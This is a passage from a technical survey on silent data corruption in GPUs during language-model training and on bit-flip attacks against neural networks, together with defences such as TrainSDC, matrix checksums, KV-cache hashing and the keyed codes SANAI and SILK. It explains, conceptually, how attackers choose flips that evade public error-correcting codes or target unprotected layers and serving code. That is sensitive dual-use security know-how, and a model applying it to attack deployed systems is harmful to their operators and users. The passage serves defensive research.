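The two ByteDance studies differ on whether memory is a source of errors. Zheng and colleagues rule it out because error correction protects it, but Lei and colleagues describe a GPU on which one bit flipped in memory and the error correction didn't respond. Calculation is still the main problem, since seven of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined closely made errors in calculation and one in memory.

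### What the errors do to a model

Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent corruption. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, with settings that made healthy machines produce identical results to the last bit, so any difference came from the fault. The training loss, which measures the model's error and is what engineers usually watch, looked the same on every machine. But the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily from the correct ones. One machine worked perfectly for 450 steps before its weights began to drift.

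A fault can change a model's weights without making the model worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B to answer questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine. Their answers differed no more than if the training data had been reordered. But on one machine the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model scored 0% on a reading test, compared with 90.8% for the model from the healthy machine. Similar jumps earlier in training did no lasting harm, because the model had time to recover. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, an Amazon study that also used real faulty hardware, found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

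Real faults are hard to control, so other researchers inject artificial ones. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in the inputs to a GPU's matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The inputs were in bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format with eight exponent bits. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. Faults did far more harm in the backward pass, which computes the gradients used to update the weights, than in the forward pass, which makes the predictions.

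Training software usually shrinks any gradient that is too large, and this prevented most of the severe damage. But shrinking an infinite gradient reduces every gradient in that step to zero. On a large job, where GPUs pool their gradients, one faulty GPU could waste that step's work on every GPU.

Altenbernd and colleagues also tested repair software that detects a sudden jump in the size of the weight updates and then redoes the step. Without the repair, and with a fault every 100 steps on average, the smallest model finished 10,000 steps with a loss of 3.61 instead of 3.50, which set it back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps. Redoing the flagged steps brought the loss back to 3.50 and added about 1% to the running time. The fault rate was far above anything operators report, and they switched the fault off during each repeated step, whereas the fault in a defective GPU might recur.

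### Errors that fade and errors that last

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the calculations in which an error does lasting damage. In a language model's attention layers, each token has a query, a key and a value. Multiplying queries by keys determines how strongly each token draws on the others, and the values carry the information it draws. The researchers corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps of two small models.

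Errors in the values, or in the layers that follow attention, made the loss jump, but later training largely erased the effect. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. The model turns the products of queries and keys into proportions that add up to 1, so even a badly wrong product gives a plausible-looking result, and the weights then learn from the wrong tokens. An engineer who watches for jumps in the loss would therefore notice the errors that later training largely erases, but could miss the more lasting errors in the queries and keys.

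TrainSDC therefore protects different calculations in different ways:

- It computes the queries and keys twice in every layer and compares 128-bit fingerprints of the results.
- In four layers, it measures how much the signal grows or shrinks and compares this across GPUs. They all hold the same weights, so one that differs sharply is suspect.
- It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards.

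If either of the first two checks raises an alarm, the system discards the step and repeats it. The scaling makes errors smaller without detecting them. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by a power of two, and the reverse flip divides it by the same amount. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent bits 01101011. Flipping the fourth bit from the left, a 0, makes the gradient 65,536 times too large. Scaling by 2¹⁵ changes the exponent bits to 01111010, so flipping the same bit makes the gradient 65,536 times too small. This is less harmful, because a gradient that is too small contributes nothing to the update, but a huge one can overwhelm it. The leftmost bit is still 0 after scaling, so flipping it would still make the gradient huge.

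Xia and colleagues tested the system on models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training collapsed, while protected training ended with a loss within 0.001 of a clean run's. Protection increased running time by 1.65% for the larger model and 6.76% for the smaller one.

When each fault corrupted only ten numbers, scaling alone removed at least 95% of the damage. The signal check caught just 17 of 48 such faults in one model and 7 of 48 in the other.

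TrainSDC relies on an error not repeating when the same GPU redoes the calculation. ByteDance's evidence only partly supports this, because the defects are permanent, though many cause errors only intermittently. Lei and colleagues ran one training job 50 times on a faulty GPU, and it went wrong once. On the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, replays of the suspect work failed at rates ranging from once in 100 million times to every time. A second calculation on the same GPU will usually expose an intermittent fault, but a constant fault could produce the same wrong answer twice. Repeating the work on a different GPU avoids this problem.

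### Checking the multiplication itself

A hash of the stored weights can detect changes in memory but not errors in the chip's arithmetic. If a GPU reads the weight 5, multiplies it by 2 and gets 42, the weight is still 5 and the hash still matches. During training, the wrong result also feeds into the next update of the weights. A hash taken after that update would match the damaged weights, so later checks would pass.

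Checksums carried through the multiplication can catch the error. Suppose the input matrix A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the weight matrix B has rows (5, −3) and (2, 7). The product AB should have rows (12, 1) and (11, 18), but a fault turns the 18 into 50.

The check relies on two ways of reaching the same totals. One is to multiply the matrices and add up each row of the result. The other is to add up each row of B first, which gives 2 and 9, and then multiply A by those sums:

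2 × 2 + 1 × 9 = 13

1 × 2 + 3 × 9 = 29

In symbols, (AB)**1** = A(B**1**), where **1** is a column of ones. The column totals work the same way. Adding down the columns of A gives 3 and 4, and multiplying these by B gives 23 and 19.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row total | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Row 2 | 11 | 18 → **50** | 29 → **61** | 29 |
| Column total | 23 | 19 → **51** | | |
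| Expected | 23 | 19 | | |

The totals for row 2 and column 2 are both 32 too high, so the error is where they cross, and subtracting 32 there restores the 18. The check adds little computation for large matrices. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and computing the expected row totals takes only 17 million more.

However, the method can miss a flipped weight. If the 7 in B becomes −121 before the calculation starts, B's row sums change too, so both routes give −115 and −355. When the weights are fixed, a defender can prevent this by saving the row sums 2 and 9 while the model is clean. The expected totals are then still 13 and 29, so the check catches errors in both the stored weights and the arithmetic.

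Rounding causes more trouble in practice. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so rounding can shift each result by up to 1. Over a row of thousands of results, the accumulated rounding can hide a real error. Ma and colleagues tried matrix checksums on their faulty machines and couldn't detect errors reliably.

Lei and colleagues avoided the rounding problem by computing the checksum from the GPU's 32-bit sums of products, before the GPU rounds them to bfloat16. In tests with injected errors, this detected errors about 10,000 times smaller than a checksum of the rounded results could. The system repeats any suspicious calculation while the GPU is idle and reports an incident only if the results differ. Checking only a sample of the calculations kept the total slowdown at 0.86%.

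Rounding may not fully explain Ma and colleagues' result. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the faults occurred outside the matrix units, where such a checksum would not detect them. ByteDance's experience makes this plausible. It found 12 of its 18 incidents with a different check, which compares intermediate results that training software often computes twice to save memory. The two results should be identical, whatever kind of operation produced them.

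### Flipped bits in program code

An attacker can also damage the code that uses the weights instead of the weights themselves. GPUBreach took over the GPU and then changed an instruction in NVIDIA's library, but other attacks need only one or two bit flips and no control of the GPU.

FrameFlip targets OpenBLAS, a mathematics library that many programs use for matrix multiplication on ordinary processors. It flips a bit in a branch instruction, which decides what the program does next, so the multiplication gives wrong results. Because models share the library, the same flip works on different models.

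Other attacks target compiled models. A compiler can turn a neural network into a standalone program, with the network's structure written into the machine code. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied 16 such programs and found an average of 16,599 vulnerable code bits in each. An attacker who knows the model's structure but none of its weights can compile several models with the same structure and different weights, then look for bits that seriously damage all of them when flipped. About 70% of the bits chosen this way also worked on the victim, compared with 2% for a basic search. In real Rowhammer attacks, an average of 1.4 flips reduced a model to guessing, and quantising the weights gave no protection.

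*JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks the software that serves language models. To save time, this software compiles the model's operations while it runs and keeps the compiled versions for reuse. Code on the CPU chooses a version for each request and sends the work to the GPU. Flipping one bit in that code can reverse one of its decisions. Depending on the bit, the GPU may skip necessary work and produce gibberish, or the request may take a valid but extremely slow path.

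The attacker needs to know the serving software, which is public, but nothing about the model. In real attacks on four language models, a single bit flip raised the response time from about one second to between 76 and 107 seconds without changing the output text.

Encrypting or shuffling the weights doesn't hinder any of these attacks, because none of them uses the weights. Hiding the code might hinder them, since ObfusBFA's random padding of program code should invalidate a list of target bits prepared on another copy of the software. But the padding would have to cover the serving software too, and Wang and colleagues didn't test their attack against the padding. SECDED memory would correct the single flip that JITterFlip needs, but the machine they attacked didn't have it.

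A hash of the weights wouldn't detect the code attacks, because they leave the weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues also tried LM-Fix, which tests the whole model on a fixed text. It detected and repaired all four flips they made in the weights, but the code attacks still produced gibberish or slow answers. Their results don't show whether LM-Fix detected the gibberish attack. It probably should have if the test ran through the damaged code, but restoring the weights can't repair a fault in the code. A test that checks only the output would miss the attack that slows answers.

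Each attack therefore needs a check that covers the code or its behaviour. BitShield builds checks into a compiled model to protect its code and weights. According to Wang and colleagues, these checks don't cover shared libraries such as OpenBLAS or the serving code that JITterFlip attacks. An owner could check those by hashing the code in memory and comparing the hash with a value recorded at installation.

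Wang and colleagues recommend monitoring response times to catch the slow attack. A fixed test with a time limit could catch both effects, since gibberish would not match the expected output and the slow route would exceed the limit. The owner would then have to reload the software from a clean copy.

### Cached attention data

A language model stores the keys and values of the text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. When many requests start with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, the serving software vLLM keeps one copy of that data and shares it. A single bit flip in that copy can affect every request that uses it.

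Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated such flips in the shared bfloat16 values. At 13 of the 16 bit positions, the answers almost always stayed fluent but could differ from the originals. In one example, a list of suggested names for an atom included "Oxygen" instead of "Helium". Flipping the lowest bit changed about 20% of the answers that used the damaged data, and flipping the top exponent bit changed 92%, usually into obvious nonsense. Requests that began with other text were unaffected in all 120 trials.

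The share of altered answers stayed roughly constant over 100 consecutive requests because the software reads the shared data but never rewrites it. Frequently used data can stay in memory indefinitely.

Hiding the weights doesn't protect this data, which the model creates from the users' text as it runs. Checking the weights won't reveal damage to it, and a test with a fixed text would probably miss the damage too, because the test wouldn't normally use the damaged copy. Giving each group of customers a separate copy limits how far an error spreads, but loses some of the savings from sharing.

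Hashing the shared data itself does work. Yamamoto and Matsuura's software records a SHA-256 hash when a block of data is complete, checks it before each reuse and recomputes the block if the data has changed. This caught all 120 test flips with no false alarms, though a flip between the check and the GPU's next read would still go undetected.

The check caused no measurable slowdown, but the test machine handled one request at a time and its processor and GPU shared the same memory. On an ordinary graphics card, each check would have to copy about 2.25 MB per block to the processor, so a busy service could slow down noticeably. The hash also can't reveal an arithmetic error made while the model creates the block, because the hash would be computed from data that is already wrong. Computing the block twice before storing it would catch most such errors.

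vLLM's maintainers declined to add the check because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. Nobody has yet used Rowhammer to hit a chosen block of shared data. An accidental flip needs no attacker, though, and on a card without error correction it could alter answers for as long as the block stays in memory.

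## Putting secret keys inside checks and error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code follows fixed and usually published rules, so an attacker can work out in advance which bit flips will defeat it. A small secret key prevents this by hiding which bits the code checks together, even from an attacker who knows how the code works. Two designs from 2026 apply this idea to neural networks. SANAI uses a keyed code to repair weights, and SILK uses keyed checks to reject altered data before it can affect a result.

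### Flips that a public code misses

In the miniature code described earlier, the eight bits 01001011 hold a weight of 5, and the memory controller checks for groups with an odd number of 1s. If an attacker flips the bits at positions 1, 2, 3 and 8, memory holds 10101010. Every group still has an even number of 1s, so the controller detects no error and passes on a weight of −3.

The attacker doesn't need to know the weight, because each group contains an even number of the flipped positions, so the flips cancel out whatever the bits were. All linear codes, which include most codes used in memory, have the same weakness. *On Galois LCD codes and LCPs of codes over mixed alphabets* (2024) shows that such a code can't detect a fault that is itself a valid codeword, meaning a word that passes every check. An attacker can also flip more bits in a codeword than a public code can correct, such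 as five when it can correct only four.

XORing each word with a secret string of random bits before storing it doesn't help, for the same reason that counter-mode encryption doesn't. A flip in the stored word becomes a flip at the same position after unmasking, so the four flips still cancel.

Secretly reordering the bits works better, because the attacker no longer knows which stored bits correspond to positions 1, 2, 3 and 8. Of the 70 ways to flip four of eight bits, only 14 go undetected by this code, so the attacker's chance of success drops from 100% to 20%. Codes with more check bits lower it much further.

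*On Locally Decodable Codes in Resource Bounded Channels* (2019) credits this idea to Lipton, whose 1994 scheme uses both a secret order and a secret mask. The order makes errors chosen by an attacker land in random positions. The mask stops an attacker who can read the stored word from working out the order, as *Locally Decodable Codes with Randomized Encoding* (2020) explains. A short random seed can generate both secrets, according to Guruswami and Smith's *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (2010).

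### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle and take it to mean that security should depend only on keeping the key secret. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws the broader lesson from the second and third rules that any secret may leak, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

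Model weights make a poor secret by that standard. They take up gigabytes, are expensive to replace and are often public. An attacker can also guess that most are close to zero. A 128-bit key takes up 16 bytes and is independent of the model, so an owner can use it to protect a model whose weights are public. If the key leaks, the owner can generate another and recompute the checks without retraining.

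The principle also implies that in a fair test, the attacker knows everything except the key, including the model, the code and its settings. RADAR's mask has a key too, but it is only 16 bits long.

### How SANAI stores its repair data

*SANAI*, which Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues published in November 2026, protects a quantised model in four steps:

1. It finds the fragile layers by flipping 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy. It protects the most fragile layers first, until they make up a chosen share of the model, usually 10% to 40%.
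2. It encodes only the leading three to five bits of each weight in those layers. The version for language models takes four bits from each of 12 weights and adds 88 parity bits, which allow it to correct 12 errors. A lighter version covers 24 weights with 32 parity bits and corrects four.
3. It writes the parity bits over the lowest bits of weights in the sturdier layers, called carriers, so the model takes up no extra memory.
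4. It uses the key to decide which weights share a codeword.

The key also disguises the parity bits. In the simplest version, SANAI XORs each parity bit with a key bit and writes the result into the lowest bit of a carrier weight. For example, a parity bit of 1 and a key bit of 0 give 1, which changes a carrier weight of 6 to 7. Decoding with the wrong key gives random parity bits. With 3% of the bits in its protected layers flipped, ResNet-18 scored 94.7% on CIFAR-10 with the right key and 44.6% with the wrong one.

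For language models, SANAI ranks layers by multiplying each weight by its gradient, because a ranking by weight size alone missed the small attention layers that attackers choose. When the ranking missed the attacked layer in Qwen2-0.5B, ten bit flips did as much damage as they would without a defence.

### Adjacent and scattered grouping

Suppose a layer has nine weights in three codewords, and the code can correct one error per codeword. A bit search often picks weights close together, so the attacker flips the sign bits of weights 4, 5 and 6, shown in bold.

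| Grouping | Codeword A | Codeword B | Codeword C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 1, 2, 3 | **4**, **5**, **6** | 7, 8, 9 |
| Scattered by the key | 7, **4**, 2 | 9, **5**, 1 | 3, 8, **6** |

With adjacent grouping, codeword B has three errors and the repair fails. Scattered grouping leaves one error in each codeword, so the code corrects all three. Scattering changes only the grouping and leaves the weights where they are in memory, so the attacker can still hit any chosen weight but can't choose which flips share a codeword.

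A code that corrects *t* errors can repair a codeword only if it contains at most *t*. Scattering makes that limit harder to exceed, though it doesn't raise it. For a layer with 1,000 codewords and *t* = 4, an attacker who knows the grouping needs five flips to break one codeword. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that an attacker without the key needs about 400. That estimate is conservative, because 400 random flips have only a 6% chance of putting five or more in the same codeword, and the chance reaches 50% at roughly 680 flips.

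The language-model version has a second safeguard, which doesn't depend on the key. Each codeword covers 12 weights, with one sign bit each, and can correct 12 errors, so an attacker who flips only sign bits can never cause more errors than the code can correct.

### Tests against chosen flips

Rahaman and colleagues used a gradient search to choose 500 bit flips that reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 10.1%. With adjacent grouping, accuracy stayed at 10.1% because 22 codewords contained more than four errors, including one with 14. When they scattered the groups and flipped the same bits, no codeword had more than three errors, and accuracy returned to 94.9%. The lighter code protected only 10% of the model in this test.

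That coverage wasn't enough on ImageNet. SANAI corrected every codeword in the protected part of ResNet-18, but 500 flips cut accuracy to 1.5% because some hit the unprotected 90%. With 100 flips, accuracy was 75.4%. Small networks did worse even with the stronger code. After 500 flips on CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 recovered to 64.1% and EfficientNet-B0 only to 10.3%.

Language models recovered fully when the flips fell within the protected layers. Ten flips lowered the MMLU score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 71.0% to 27.0%, and SANAI restored it to 71.0%. A stealthier attack, SilentStriker, used 160 flips to lower the score from 70.0% to 37.0% while keeping the text fluent, and SANAI also reversed this drop.

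In a tougher test, an attacker who knew the code flipped two bits in some weights to put 13 errors in each targeted codeword. The table shows the perplexity of Qwen2-0.5B after repair. Without errors, the perplexity is 17.65.

| Errors | Adjacent grouping | Scattered, no key | Scattered, attacker has the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 48.1 | 17.65 | 50.4 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

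Rahaman and colleagues point out that at 650 errors, scattering reduces the damage even if the attacker has the key. Their figures for 1,300 errors show the opposite, so a stolen key can remove the benefit of scattering.

The tests don't cover an attacker who deliberately avoids the protected layers. The "adaptive" attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct flipped 1.17 million sign bits, all in one protected layer, where the code was certain to correct them. When SANAI covered only 10% or 20% of that model, the attacked layer was unprotected and MMLU stayed at 27.0%. The key doesn't hide which layers are fragile, so an attacker could repeat the ranking and target the unprotected ones.

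### What the 12% figure means

*SANAI* claims that models stay within about one point of their normal accuracy with up to 12% of bits flipped. The main tests put errors only in the protected layers and left the carriers clean. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the protected layers made up 19.3% of the model, so 12% of their bits is about 2.3% of all its bits. Its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.1%. Most of the image classifiers did about as well, but the vision transformer ViT-B/16 dropped from 85.6% to 77.9%.

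The tests on language models used lower error rates, up to 8% for perplexity and 6% for exam scores. Perplexity barely changed in the larger models, but at a 6% error rate Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of carrier space in the exam tests, which forced some parity into the damaged layers. None of these tests put errors in the input embedding or output layers, which an attacker could target.

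The assumption that the carriers have no errors is strong, because lowering a chip's voltage can cause errors anywhere and a Rowhammer attacker can target the carriers too. In a separate test, the team corrupted the carriers of ResNet-18 at the same rate. Accuracy was 93.9% with 6% of bits flipped and 89.3% with 12%. The second result is surprisingly good because a codeword with 136 stored bits would contain about 16 errors on average at that rate, and the code can correct only 12.

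The language-model results raise a similar question about storage. Each protected weight needs 7.3 parity bits, so protecting 40% of a model means storing about 4.9 bits in every remaining weight. Overwriting five of a weight's eight bits can move it by up to 16 steps, yet the reported perplexities of nine language models are the same to two decimal places with and without SANAI. The paper attributes this to each weight that stores parity bits moving by at most one low-order step, which would be true if it stored one bit but not five. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the claim that storing repair data doesn't reduce accuracy is less certain for language models than for image classifiers, which need less repair data.

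*SANAI* applies its code only to quantised weights and doesn't mention biases or normalisation values. CoarseHammer targets exactly those parameters, so SANAI would need to protect them separately.

### The small circuit only detects

SANAI's hardware checker adds 0.41% to the area of a small test accelerator and doesn't slow it down. It only detects errors and leaves the repair to software. Correcting errors in hardware would have required a buffer as large as the whole weight file.

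The circuit also uses the key differently. It checks 16 neighbouring weights at a time, instead of scattering them, and XORs their parity with a secret stream of bits. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could predict the stream after seeing about 40 bits of it, and suggest using a stronger cipher.

A stronger cipher wouldn't solve the other problem, which is that a mask doesn't stop flips that turn one valid codeword into another. The circuit detects any pattern of up to four flips in a block, but some patterns of five would pass whatever the key, and the software would never receive the signal to start a repair. The only protection against this attack is that producing five exact flips within 16 bytes would be very hard with Rowhammer.

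### How SILK checks data as it arrives

SILK, the circuit by Qi and colleagues that checks weights as the chip reads them, is designed for a stronger attacker, who can read, change, reorder or replay anything in memory outside the chip. The design assumes that the chip itself is secure. SILK also protects activations (the signals passing between layers) and cached attention data.

SILK hides a 36-bit keyed check in each unit of 512 weights. Writing a check into the weights changes them, which would normally make the check wrong. SILK avoids this by computing each unit's check from that unit's upper bits and the earlier units. The unit's lowest bits go into the next unit's check, and a final 128-bit tag covers the last unit's lowest bits.

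SILK uses a secret table of equations to check the lowest bit of each weight. In a small example with four weights, the first equation adds bits 1, 3 and 4, and the second adds bits 2 and 3. Each result is 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. If the lowest bits are 0, 1, 1 and 0, the results are 1 and 0. Suppose the key requires 0 and 1. Flipping either bit 3 alone or bits 1 and 2 together corrects both results, and SILK picks whichever change harms the model less.

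With 512 bits and 36 equations, the method has a great many solutions to choose from. On TinyLlama, putting the check in fixed positions raised perplexity by 29.5%. Choosing the bits instead reduced the increase to 0.45%, and adjusting later weights to compensate reduced it to 0.07%.

Activations and cached data change too quickly for this method, so SILK uses spare codes instead. An 8-bit number can represent −128, but many models use only −127 to 127. SILK uses −128 as a second zero, so every zero can carry one bit of the check without changing its value. If a unit has too few zeros, SILK overwrites the lowest bits of selected values. It stored 85% of the check bits in 8-bit cached data this way. On a set of mathematics questions, the checked cache lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Checks in fixed positions lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 9.1 points.

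The chip holds each weight unit that passes its check in a buffer and computes with it only once the next unit also passes. The delay is necessary because an attacker who understands how SILK chooses its bits can make a single 36-bit check up to 2⁹ times easier to pass. Changing one unit makes the next unit's check unpredictable, which limits the chance of computing with forged weights to about one in a billion. The chip releases a result only if the full tag matches, and the chance of that happening with forged weights is below one in 10³⁶. These figures come from a mathematical analysis because forgeries this rare are impossible to measure. Experiments with checks of 4 to 8 bits agreed with the analysis.

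Reading cached attention data took 0.56% to 1.50% longer in simulation, compared with 0.41% for weights. The circuit's large area is still the main drawback. SILK also stores quantisation scales in a separate protected region. The same storage would suit biases and normalisation values, which Qi and colleagues don't discuss.

### Repair or detection

SANAI can repair weights without a clean copy, but only up to a fixed number of errors per codeword. Past that limit, a code may damage the weights further. Rahaman and colleagues built a hardware version that corrected up to two errors per block. When they gave it blocks with three errors, it silently wrote wrong weights in 47% of them. Their lighter software code caught 97% of the codewords that had one more error than it could correct, and miscorrected the other 3%.

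SILK has no such limit, because the chance of forging a tag is the same whether an attacker changes one bit or a million. But a tag can't restore the original bits, so the owner needs a clean copy to reload. An attacker could also use SILK to stop the service, because the chip locks the key after 64 failed checks. On memory without error correction, a single damaged unit might cause all 64 if the system kept rereading it. Qi and colleagues exclude denial of service from the threats they address.

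Detection is usually enough for a server, because flips are rare and reloading is easy. Detection alone is impractical when errors are common, as in a device that saves power by running its memory at a very low voltage. If one bit in 10,000 is wrong, an 8 KB block contains six or seven errors on average, and only about one block in 700 would pass its tag check. Such a device needs correction, but SANAI can't provide it for 4-bit models because their weights don't have enough spare low-order bits to hold the parity.

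A system can also correct errors first and authenticate afterwards, so that the tag catches any false repair. SILK allows for this by excluding errors that the memory has already corrected from its limit of 64. *Revisiting Residue Codes for Modern Memories* (2021) fits both error correction and a short hash into the space that memory already sets aside for error correction, using a more compact code that frees 40 bits in every 64 bytes. The hash would need a secret key, because otherwise an attacker who knew the weights could work out which of its bits to flip as well.
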